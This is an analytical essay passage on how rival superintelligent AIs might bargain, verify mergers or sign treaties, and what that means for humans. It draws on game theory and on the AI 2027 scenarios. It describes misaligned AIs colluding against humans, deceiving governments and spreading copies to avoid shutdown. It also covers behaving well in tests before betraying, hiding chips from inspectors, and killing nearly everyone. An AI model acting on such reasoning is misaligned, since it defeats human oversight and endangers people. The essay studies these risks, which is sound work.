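This follows from his view that rules of justice exist because they are useful to those who keep them. People respect one another's property because they all gain from the resulting peace and security. If everyone already had more than enough, or cared about strangers as much as about themselves, such rules would be unnecessary. Hume argued that they would be equally useless between parties so unequal that the stronger one never suffers from taking what it wants. His weak creatures are null players, and he reaches the same conclusion about them as the game theorists, by different reasoning.

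Hume did not think that gentleness could be relied on. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to the native peoples of America, and that they had abandoned humanity as well as justice. He also saw that the weak can sometimes divide the strong. He thought that men acting together had the strength to keep women without property, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by charm and persuasion and so win a share of society's rights. Humans with a friend among the AIs would be hoping to win a share in a similar way.

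Two modern philosophers resist the idea that a bargain between unequal parties settles what is just. One of them, David Gauthier, argued in 1986 that morality rests on the terms rational people would agree to for their mutual benefit, but he did not allow people to improve their starting position by making others worse off. The 48 and 32 units that A and B could win by force would therefore not count as legitimate baselines, and anything humans owned before the AIs arrived would still be theirs.

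In the earlier table, Gauthier's restriction protects H's 10 units but gives H no claim on the surplus, because H contributes nothing to it. AIs that do not need humans would also have little reason to follow the restriction. In Gauthier's theory, people have reason to respect each other's starting positions because they expect to gain from cooperating later, and he accepted that this kind of morality does not cover those who cannot contribute.

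John Rawls argued in 1971 that giving each party what its threats can secure is not a conception of justice. He asked instead what principles people would choose if they did not know their own strength, talents or place in society. Alexander's older and younger AIs are in a partly similar position when they promise each other mercy before knowing which is stronger. But Rawls adopted Hume's assumption that the parties are close enough in power that none can dominate the rest, so his theory does not directly cover humans facing superintelligent AIs.

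None of these arguments changes what the core predicts for AIs that are indifferent to humans. But we can't infer from that prediction what humans are owed, just as we can't infer from B's 42 units what B deserves. A and B could do humans a terrible wrong even if they kept every promise to each other.

Moral rules would change the prediction if the AIs followed them, and a rule can help humans without mentioning them. In the fuller version of Vohra and Ray's theory, a group that leaves must divide its gains by the same bargaining rule that applies to everyone else. If A and B dropped H, they would have to split the 100 units 58–42. Under a deal that gives A 58 units, B 37 and H 5, B would like to leave with A, but A would still get 58, so it has no reason to go.

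The rule prevents B from offering A 59 units and keeping 41, an offer that would lead both to abandon H. With the rule in place, the deal is one of the solutions their theory allows, although H is still a null player. H gets its 5 units because A and B keep to a fixed way of dealing with each other, even when both could gain by departing from it.

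## Whether AIs could verify a merger

In the examples so far, A and B could hand everything to a merged agent and know what they were getting. Suppose instead that B proposes a merger, shows A a program and promises to transfer its assets. Before accepting, A needs to be confident of four things:

- The program B shows is the one that will actually run.
- That program has the goals B claims for it.
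- B has handed over everything, and has kept no hidden factories, weapons or copies of itself.
- No outsider, such as the company that made B, can alter the program or shut it down later.

The confidence A needs depends on its alternative to merging. Say A gets its agreed 58 units if all four conditions hold, and nothing if any of them fails. If A is 95 per cent sure of each, and its doubts are independent, it is about 81 per cent sure of all four. Its share is then worth 47.2 units, slightly less than the 48 it expects from war. If A is 96 per cent sure of each, its share is worth 49.3 units and it should merge.

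A needs less certainty if war would be more destructive. If fighting would destroy 80 of the 100 units, A could expect only 12 units from war and 52 from a deal, so being 70 per cent sure of each condition would be enough.

### Building a successor together

If B sends A a file and says it is B's own program, A cannot tell by studying the file whether B actually runs it. Dai's joint construction avoids this problem because A and B can agree on the new program line by line, each keep a copy, and watch it being installed on a computer.

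They would still need to trust the computer. If B supplied the chips, it might have built in a way to take control later. A could check by dismantling a random sample. If B had tampered with a tenth of the chips, a sample of 50 would miss the tampering only about 0.5 per cent of the time. But if one altered chip among thousands were enough to give B control, the sample would probably miss it.

AIs that can merge only by rewriting themselves to share a goal would need a third party to confirm the change, which is why Dai thought mergers might stop once only two blocs were left. Even with three blocs, the inspector would have a stake in the result, because a merger of A and B would leave C facing a stronger rival. C might therefore falsely report that one of them had cheated.

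The last two blocs could try to write a small inspection program together to serve as their third party. It would examine both of them and report only whether each had made the change. A simple inspector would be easier to check than a successor, but it would have to recognise goals inside two existing minds, and A and B would have to be sure that it was examining the real minds. AIs that could do this could probably build a successor too, so Dai's stopping point matters most for minds whose values cannot be transferred to a new agent.

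### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what agents could achieve if they could read each other's programs perfectly, usually using the prisoner's dilemma as their example. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026), Oesterheld describes a version in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Taking the dollar, or *defecting*, is better for a selfish player whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get $1 each instead of the $3 each they would get if both gave, or *cooperated*.

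In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit programs instead of choosing directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, each gets $3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

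He proved that programs of this kind can enforce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. If the worst that A and B can do to each other is go to war, they could enforce any split that gives A between 48 and 68 units. Readable programs would help them keep a bargain, but not choose which one to strike. The result also relies heavily on the shared computer, which prevents a player from showing one program and running another.

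Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs would defect against each other if somebody added an irrelevant comment to one of them. Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs checked whether their opponents contained a particular word. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

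A sturdier approach is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and it may seem that neither could ever find one. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they can. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. The argument runs as follows:

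1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of S, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and S is true.
3. The system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both FairBots therefore find their proofs and cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. As long as the logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anybody, and so misses a chance to exploit them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

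The outcome also depends on what a program does by default when it has no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyzed a match between a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, and a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other without changing the length of any proof, so the two must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting one cooperates. A trusting AI can therefore lose to a suspicious one even when each can read the other's code.

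A program can also predict its opponent's choice by simulating it. If both programs always did this, they would never finish, because every simulation would start another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of simulations between two such programs takes 20 runs on average to reach one that cooperates outright, and all the earlier runs then copy that choice. Against this program, one that always defects gets an average of $1.15, while one that cooperates gets $3.

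With three players, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates both of the others 95 per cent of the time, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help, because if A sees B defect, A may not be able to tell whether B defected unprovoked or was punishing C.

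Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. The programs can then support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than it could secure against the others. Simulation without the shared list cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. Larger groups of AIs would therefore need some shared, trusted mechanism before they could rely on simulating one another.

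### When checking costs something

Simulating a powerful AI might be expensive. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. If Alice can't check the AI, she leaves her money in the bank.

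Suppose Bobble shares enough code for Alice to find out what the AI will do, at a cost of $7,000. Bobble would never cheat if she always checked, so she would be wasting her money, but it would always cheat if she never checked. They can still do business if Alice checks five times out of six and Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Trusting Bobble without checking then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, the same as a check. Cheating works only when Alice does not check, so it earns Bobble an average of $150,000 ÷ 6 = $25,000, the same as its honest share. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had stayed out, and Bobble $25,000.

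If a check cost $1,000, Alice would still check five times out of six, but Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. If a check cost more than $20,000, she would be better off leaving her money in the bank. Some cheating remains as long as checking costs anything, but cheap checks can make it rare.

Being easy to simulate benefits Bobble as well as Alice, which suggests that AIs may have reason to let others inspect them. But Kovařík and colleagues also found games in which being easy to simulate hurts both sides, because their cooperation depended on one of them keeping something private. Even the game between Alice and Bobble has another equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice stays away without checking.

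### When the program is a neural network

All these methods assume that one agent can obtain another's program, but they differ in what the agent must then be able to do with it.

| Method | What the agent must be able to do | How it fares with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts | Compare two files | Works for exact copies, but not for separately trained networks |
| Proof | Derive what the program will do | May be impossible for a large network |
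| Simulation | Run the program without its reacting to the test | Needs no understanding of the network, but fails if the network can recognise the test |

One network cannot make sense of the numbers that determine another's behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "representational bottleneck". It also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave. The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because A and B need to check only one successor, which they could design to be easier to check.

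Simulation is the most promising method for neural networks, because running a network does not require understanding it. But Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated AI cannot tell it is in a simulation, or cannot react if it can. This assumption may not hold for a merger. If B could tell the real handover from a test, it could behave well in every test and then betray A. To prevent this, A would have to simulate the handover of an entire industrial economy convincingly enough to fool B.

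Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. If the players use fixed programs without randomising, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, in which nobody reads any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Black-box testing leaves room for this deception because it shows only how a program responds to chosen inputs, and the program could act differently on any other input. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with a current concern that AI models may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

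Partial information can still help. In experiments with simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible. One of the programs cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to its opponent being a cooperative type. This is closer to how A would have to decide about B. Unlike FairBot, though, such a program can end up cooperating with an opponent that defects.

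### Faked programs, unreadable goals and hidden copies

Barasz and colleagues describe the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as artificial. B could send A a harmless program while running a different one. One possible defence is attested hardware. The chip's maker builds in a secret key, and when a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. A distant party can then check which program is running. Cloud-computing companies already offer such checks. They are reliable only if the maker is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key from the chip. They also don't reveal the program's goals or what is running on other chips.

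Reading the program's goals would be much harder. By 2026, researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside networks, could find patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts and sometimes trace how a model arrived at an answer. But they could not list all of a large model's goals or prove that such a list was complete. The companies that make these models have full access to their numbers and good reasons to want such a list. A rival AI might have less access, and the AI it was examining could be trying to mislead it. Still, AIs capable of fighting a major war might be far better at this research than humans are today.

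A and B could make the task easier by choosing a design that is easier to read. Lin and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by having language models write strategies as computer code and revise them in response to other players' code. This worked in simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents forage together, but those tasks gave the players little reason to deceive one another. Misleading code could also distort a language model's judgement of another program, so that judgement is a weaker basis for a merger than a proof.

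Engineers have proved that some compilers and operating-system kernels meet precise specifications. A and B could attempt a similar proof for the part of their successor that weighs their goals and chooses plans. But the proof would need a precise definition of a paperclip, or of whatever else A wants. If the definition is a neural network that scores possible outcomes, the proof can show that the successor seeks high scores, but not that high scores mean more paperclips.

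A can partly avoid this problem because it does not need to understand B's goals. Each AI could contribute its own network for scoring outcomes, and the successor could combine the scores in a joint utility function. A would check that its own network was included with the right weight. If B contributed a network that did not reflect its real goals, this would usually hurt B rather than A.

A would still need to stop B from inflating its scores. Putting both networks on the same scale would help, though B could still exaggerate within that scale. A would also have to make sure that B's network could only produce scores and could not take control of the successor. A powerful successor might also find outcomes that A's network wrongly scored highly, such as objects that the network misclassified as paperclips.

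A and B therefore still face the problem their human makers faced, even if they build the successor together. They can agree on what goes into it, but building it jointly does not show them how it will behave. An AI that had already improved itself several times without losing its goals would have more reason to be confident. But if A and B had used different methods to do this, each might doubt that the other's had worked.

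B could also keep a copy of itself outside the deal. An AI is a file, which is much easier to hide than a missile. But a hidden copy cannot do much without computers and energy, and large data centres are hard to conceal. A therefore has more to fear from concealed hardware or weapons than from the file. Even a small arsenal could be dangerous to a successor that had disarmed, so the successor would have to keep some weapons to be safe. That would reduce the savings from disarming, which are among the main benefits of a merger.

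Transferring assets gradually could reduce the risk of either side holding back. Suppose A starts with 60 units of factories and B with 40, and each gives the successor a tenth of its original holdings in every round. If B stops after two rounds, the successor has 20 units, A has 48 and B has 32. A has given nothing to B, and the ratio of their holdings is still 3 to 2. Late in the process, the successor would be strong enough to take whatever B openly refused to hand over.

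Gradual transfer is less useful for detecting a successor with the wrong goals. Such a successor would gain by behaving well until the two AIs could no longer stop it. After five rounds it would hold 50 units, as many as A (30) and B (20) combined. Its good behaviour until then would be weak evidence of what it would do next.

### Whether humans could take part

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humans could not join coordination schemes among superintelligences. One reason he gave was that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of such minds. He thought that if there were 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, the natural outcome would be for the 20 to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

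Defenders of this view describe an AI that discovers a weapon able to kill everyone, including its rivals. The AI has already bound itself never to use such a weapon against any agent that can verify this commitment and has verifiably made the same one in return. This protects other AIs but not humans, who can neither check the AI's code nor offer any code of their own.

This example combines two obstacles, and humans might get around the first without overcoming the second. An AI loyal to humans could read the code for them and explain what it found. Humans would then need to verify only their own AI, ideally while it was still weak enough for them to examine and correct. They would still have trouble reading neural networks, but they would not have to understand all 20 superintelligences.

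Cooperation need not be ruled out by the difficulty of reading human minds either. In the example with Alice and Bobble, only Bobble, the AI, can be simulated, and both sides still gain. Alice cannot prove anything about her mind, but Bobble does not need her to, because she benefits from letting it manage her money whenever she knows it is honest. A human promise to make a sacrifice later would be harder to trust.

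The other obstacle is that the AI protects its rivals only so that they will bind themselves too. Humans who pose no threat would still be null players, even if they could read every line of its code. Verification can help them believe a good offer, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to make that offer.

Humans could also benefit from a promise they cannot read. If A wanted the successor to leave the Earth alone, A and B could write that into its goals, and A would have its own reason to check the wording. But humans could not safely give anything up in exchange unless they could tell whether A and B had made the promise.

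### AIs that humans can correct

Safety researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* extends this definition to the AI's successors and subagents, which makes a merger difficult. Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If A's owners can also correct the merged agent, they could rewrite it to serve only themselves, and B would lose its share. If they cannot, A has helped build a successor beyond human control, which its makers designed it not to do. Two corrigible AIs with different owners would face a similar conflict over whose instructions the merged agent should follow.

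Dai wrote that corrigibility would "seemingly" make such a merger impossible, but B can weigh the risk of human control against the expected result of war. If B expects 42 units from the merger and 32 from war, it would accept up to about a 24 per cent chance that A's owners would take B's entire share. If war were more destructive, B would accept a greater risk.

It also matters how long the owners keep control. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that they would rewrite the merged agent, the chance that they had done so would pass 24 per cent after 28 years. An AI that cared mainly about the distant future would find such a merger almost worthless.

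The owners could reduce the risk by limiting their own powers. For example, they could keep the ability to pause the merged agent but give up the ability to change its goals, or build a switch that works only if B's representative also agrees. Each limit would make A a more attractive partner but leave humans with less control if the merged agent turned out to have the wrong goals.

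## Treaties and divisions of territory short of a merger

If A and B cannot check a merged agent well enough to trust it, they could still divide the resources and agree to leave each other alone. Suppose each then spends 3 units on defences in case the other breaks the agreement. That leaves 94 of the 100 units, and Nash's rule gives 55 to A and 39 to B. Both get more than the 48 and 32 they expect from war.

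A can accept this deal on much weaker evidence than a merger requires. In a merger A hands over everything, so it gets 58 units if the merger is honest and nothing otherwise. A should merge only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that the merger is honest. Under the treaty A keeps its factories and weapons, so it can still fight if B cheats, though from a worse position where it can expect perhaps 40 units instead of 48. A gains by signing as long as it is more than 53 per cent sure that B will comply.

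H gets nothing from the treaty either, since A and B can sign it without H. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* uses merging as its main example, but humans can be shut out even if no merger works. The AIs only need a way to avoid war that uses fewer resources than the war would. In the example, this means A and B together must use less than 20 units on defences.

### Five arrangements, from the easiest to check to the hardest

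| Arrangement | What each side must check | What remains of the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit restraint | What the other visibly does | Everything, including any quarrel over shares |
| Division of territory | Whether the other has crossed a boundary | Separate forces, and a race to grow faster inside the boundary |
| Treaty with inspections | Declared chips and weapons, and whether there are undeclared ones | Smaller separate forces, and a reason to hide some |
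| Treaty with a jointly built enforcer | Whether the enforcer will uphold the treaty, and whether it controls most of the hardware | Separate goals, which neither side can pursue by force |
| Full merger | Whether the merged agent serves the agreed mix of goals, and whether both sides have handed over everything | None |

Tacit restraint does not require a conversation. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* imagines superintelligent AIs that cannot strike a deal because humans are supervising them. Each knows that it would accept a binding deal against the humans if it could, and that the others reason the same way. So each can act as if they had made the deal, and share the gains honestly afterwards. Each must be very confident that the others really do reason this way, because an AI that only appeared to do so could keep all the gains. The AIs would also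 have to arrive at the same division without discussing it, which would be easier if one division stood out, such as each AI keeping the data centres it already runs on.

An explicit division of territory settles each side's share and lets each see whether the other has crossed the line, but it does not limit what the other does within its own territory. Two AIs could respect every boundary and still go to war because one of them was improving too fast. In the earlier model, where war destroys a fifth of the prize, a patient party prefers to attack if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

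A treaty with inspections can limit growth as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines *verification mechanisms* as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how states could add such mechanisms to AI chips. In one kind of agreement, the chips only help to show whether each state is complying. If one cheats, the others retaliate by other means, probably including no longer complying themselves. In another kind, states would also set up common rules and a way to enforce them. Rival AIs could make either kind of agreement.

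The simplest check is whether the chips are switched off. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this the most reliable check, though it requires both sides to give up most of their computing power. Each side would also assume that the other had hidden some chips. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the original computing power could do AI research only about 5 per cent as fast. That might not matter for a few months, but over a longer period hidden clusters would favour whichever side was better at hiding its own chips and finding the other's. In their scenario an AI called Agent-4 speeds up research 70-fold, so at 5 per cent of that pace it would still work three or four times as fast as unaided humans.

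The hardest part of checking a merger is determining the parties' goals, which inspectors don't have to do when they count chips and weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a country with overwhelmingly powerful AI could reassure others, notes that several technical problems must still be solved before countries can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

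A jointly built enforcer brings that problem back. An AI strong enough to stop A or B from breaking the treaty is also strong enough to betray both, so they need to know what it will do. But its task is simpler than a merged agent's, because it can keep B out of A's territory without knowing what a paperclip is. Small errors should also do less damage. If an enforcer draws a boundary slightly wrong, A loses a little territory, whereas a merged agent with a slightly wrong idea of a paperclip might never make one. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anybody who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can make it follow a treaty. They say nobody can do this today.

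### Whether the remaining rivalry would help humans

A treaty leaves two separate AIs, either of which could bid for human support. In the earlier example, A and the humans could together expect 56 units from war, and B and the humans could expect 40. A merger worth 100 units can cover both amounts, with 4 left over. The treaty is worth only 94, so however the AIs split it, at least one of them could do better by recruiting the humans and fighting. Under the 55–39 split, either AI could do better that way.

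So the failure of a merger can help humans only if they still have enough military value. If human support can move the odds of a war by a fraction g, the two AIs need a peace worth at least 80 × (1 + g) units to make humans irrelevant. With g at 0.2, as in the example, the minimum is 96 units. A treaty worth 94 units makes humans irrelevant unless they can move the odds by more than 17.5 percentage points. If humans could move the odds by only 5 points, a peace worth 84 units would be enough.

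Humans would presumably find it harder to reach the threshold as AIs took over more of the fighting. The two AIs could also promise each other not to recruit humans, much as colonial powers sometimes divided territory without fighting over it.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has published two stories in which AIs strike such bargains. The stories can show how the parts of a settlement might fit together, but they are not evidence that AIs would reach one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and sometimes started over.

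In the ending where the race continues, an American company deploys Agent-5, an AI that its predecessor, Agent-4, designed to make the world safe for Agent-4. By early 2028 the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two want different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control over weapons and factories.

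At this point the AIs have a pact that helps both gain power, but they have not merged. Even the pact comes after December 2027, which the story gives as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

The merger follows in 2029, when Consensus-1 replaces both AIs under cover of a peace treaty between the two governments. The AIs design both its hardware and its program, and each country replaces its old chips under international monitoring.

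Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither side would back out halfway. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide data centres from the inspectors, but once most of a country's chips run the new AI, that AI will look for the hidden data centres. This arrangement defends well against a partner that cheats but poorly against a mistake in the new AI's goals, because every replaced chip makes the mistake harder to undo.

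Consensus-1 has no rival and is in no hurry, so it waits until mid-2030 to kill nearly everyone. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival. By 2035 data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that if Agent-4 had considered the Earth special, it could have preserved the planet and taken material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. Neither of the AIs that designed Consensus-1 had a reason to ask for the Earth to be preserved.

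### The three-way division of space

The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario has three AIs. Agent-4 is again misaligned, but when the American government orders its shutdown, it spreads copies of itself around the world and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. Deep-2 is its misaligned Chinese ally. The third AI, Elara-3, serves the United States.

By late November 2027, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control a good deal of military technology, and terrorist groups are starting to make biological weapons with Agent-4's help. The two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. Waiting would weaken their position, because the United States has more computing power and will soon improve Elara-3 far beyond them. They try to provoke a wider war, but the United States responds with restraint to an Iranian attack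 on a data centre. They then contact Elara-3 and offer to leave it the Earth if it will share the rest of the universe.

Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2's share is twice Agent-4's because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. To enforce the deal, the three AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, which upholds a public arms-control treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Unlike the AI of the same name in the race ending, it does not replace the three AIs or pursue a mix of their goals.

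An enforcer is only as powerful as the hardware it runs on, so this one has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs plan new treaty-compliant chips that can run only the enforcer, but they expect that making enough of them will take almost a year. Until then, the parties rely on checks that don't require trusting anyone's software. They shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables on the remaining chips so that those chips can't be used to train new AIs. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips and hope to keep them below 5 per cent of the total, while the United States watches for any growth in Agent-4's stock of biological weapons.

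Later, tamper-resistant devices confirm that servers are not training AIs, so the cables can be reconnected. The first treaty-compliant chips arrive in the spring of 2028. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI research. Even then, the three AIs are not entirely confident that they have built the secret deal into Consensus-1's goals.

The scenario therefore moves through several of the arrangements in the table. At first Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate because neither could seize power alone, so each has a reason not to betray the other even if there are no inspections. That reason is no longer sufficient once Elara-3 might soon be able to defeat them both. The parties then need inspections, and because these take too many resources to keep up, they next need an enforcer.

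This does not show that real AIs would end up with an enforcer. The scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but had problems with both. He took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the resemblance between the two stories is not independent evidence that such an enforcer would emerge. He also thought the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo comments that the story feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things happen quite often in the crisis exercises he and his colleagues run.

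### Why the weaker side got three quarters

Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost a war, so their combined share looks far too large. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, as before, and the two AIs are treated as one side with a 10 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 8 units to them and 72 to the American side. Nash's rule then gives the two AIs 18 of the 100 units, whereas in the scenario they get 75.

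The scenario gives two reasons. The American side is cautious and horrified by the deaths a war would bring. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing, and they want whole galaxies badly enough to risk annihilation.

Ordinary caution would not explain so large a concession. If the American side had square-root utility, it would still hold out for at least 65 units. For Nash's rule to leave it with 25, it would have to count the deaths in a war as a loss of about 114 units, more than the 100 that represent all of space. But those 100 units do not include the Earth. People might give up most of the distant universe to stay alive at home, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 hardly want the Earth. On this reading, the two AIs got most of their share by threatening something that mattered much more to the other side than to them.

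### Which assumption makes the difference for humans

People die in the story that ends in a merger and settle the galaxies in the story that ends in a treaty. But the stories also differ in whether any of the AIs serves humans, and *AI 2027* has a second ending that helps separate these two differences.

In that ending, the American company slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and eventually builds Safer-4, which does serve its makers. Human diplomats consider a deal with China in December 2027, and both countries have already been working on ways to verify one. Neither government is convinced that these methods would keep the other honest, so they make no deal. Seven months later, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks for an offer. Safer-4 gets most of space because its side is stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow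 the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of space. Another Consensus-1 enforces the terms.

| | No AI in the deal serves humans | A strong AI in the deal serves humans |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or pact | Race ending, 2028: humans lose control | Slowdown ending and 2026 scenario: humans keep the Earth and part of space |
| Merger | Race ending, 2029–30: humans live on for a time, then die | No example in these stories |

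In the left-hand column, humans have no protection under either arrangement. In the right-hand column, they do well under a treaty, and could do well under a merger if the AI that served them got enough weight for their goals. The most important assumption is therefore that a strong party to the deal is on the humans' side. The 2026 scenario assumes that making such an AI is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and its author admits he is more optimistic about this than his colleagues. He also thinks it more likely that at least one company will succeed because several are near the lead.

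A second assumption, that neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 cares much about the Earth, makes the humans easier to protect. Both can give up the Earth and lose almost nothing. If they had needed it, Elara-3 would have had to concede more in exchange or fight for it.

Only some humans benefit directly, too. Elara-3 and Safer-4 represent the United States and its allies, and people elsewhere depend on what the Americans decide to do for them. DeepCent-2 regards the Chinese population as an annoyance.

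Without an AI of their own, humans would have to make a treaty directly with AIs that did not care about them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models such a bargain. In the model, if an indifferent AI has strong bargaining power, humans end up below the baseline they need for the arrangement to benefit both sides, even if the AI depends on them completely. As the AI becomes more powerful, humans may not know how capable it is, and unless it can commit to the original terms, the two sides will renegotiate them to reflect its greater power. In the 2026 scenario, an enforcer prevents this, but the AIs have built it to protect their own shares, and most governments accept it without understanding what it will do.

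### Whether such unequal AIs could cooperate

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen Culp finds the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 implausible because the two are so unequal. If AI is improving quickly, a lead of a few months could make one much more intelligent than the other. DeepCent-2 would then have no way to tell whether Agent-5 was deceiving it about their common successor. Culp compares this to the lemon problem in economics, named after used cars with hidden faults. Just as a buyer who cannot spot the faults will not pay full price, a weaker AI that cannot check the successor will demand better terms to make up for the risk, and the stronger AI may refuse them.

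The standard example shows how this could prevent a merger. If B were only 60 per cent sure the merger was honest, it would demand at least 53 units instead of the 32 it expects from war. A needs at least 48, and the two demands add up to more than 100.

A treaty is less vulnerable to this objection. Suppose B is again only 60 per cent sure that A will comply, but keeps its weapons and can expect 25 units if A cheats. B would then accept about 37 units. Together with A's 48, that makes 85, well within the 94 that the treaty leaves to share. The AIs also do not need to combine their values, which Culp expects to be very slow. He puts the chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately at about 90 per cent, an estimate he describes as intuition.

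Culp accepts that a much weaker AI can still do a lot of harm. DeepCent-2 might get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. Agent-5 would therefore have a reason to make some kind of deal.

His alternative is the Russian roulette contract. Suppose that fighting would destroy both AIs with probability 0.5, leave Agent-5 in control with probability 0.4, and leave DeepCent-2 in control with probability 0.1. The two could agree to delete DeepCent-2 with probability 0.8 and Agent-5 with probability 0.2. Each would double its chance of ending up in control, and neither would have to understand the other's values. Culp notes that this contract also needs enforcing. Each AI would want proof that the other had been deleted, without giving it an opportunity to strike first, and there is no stronger third party to make sure the outcome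 is decided at random.

The contract would be worse than war for humans who could survive the fighting, because it removes the 50 per cent chance that both AIs are destroyed and leaves one of them with no rival.

Culp's point about speed is harder to address with a treaty. A division of territory needs little checking, but it does not stop the stronger AI from pulling further ahead. The weaker one would have to attack early or negotiate while it could still do serious damage, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 do in the 2026 scenario. If it waited too long, Agent-5 could take everything without a deal, and humans would then face a single AI that had no need to bargain.

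## What experiments with current AI agents show

Researchers can have language models bargain with each other in games, though they cannot yet observe superintelligent AIs negotiating. Recent games test several abilities that a deal between rival AIs would require, such as keeping promises and choosing partners. In most of these games, the models play for points and a prompt specifies their goals.

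### Reading each other's programs

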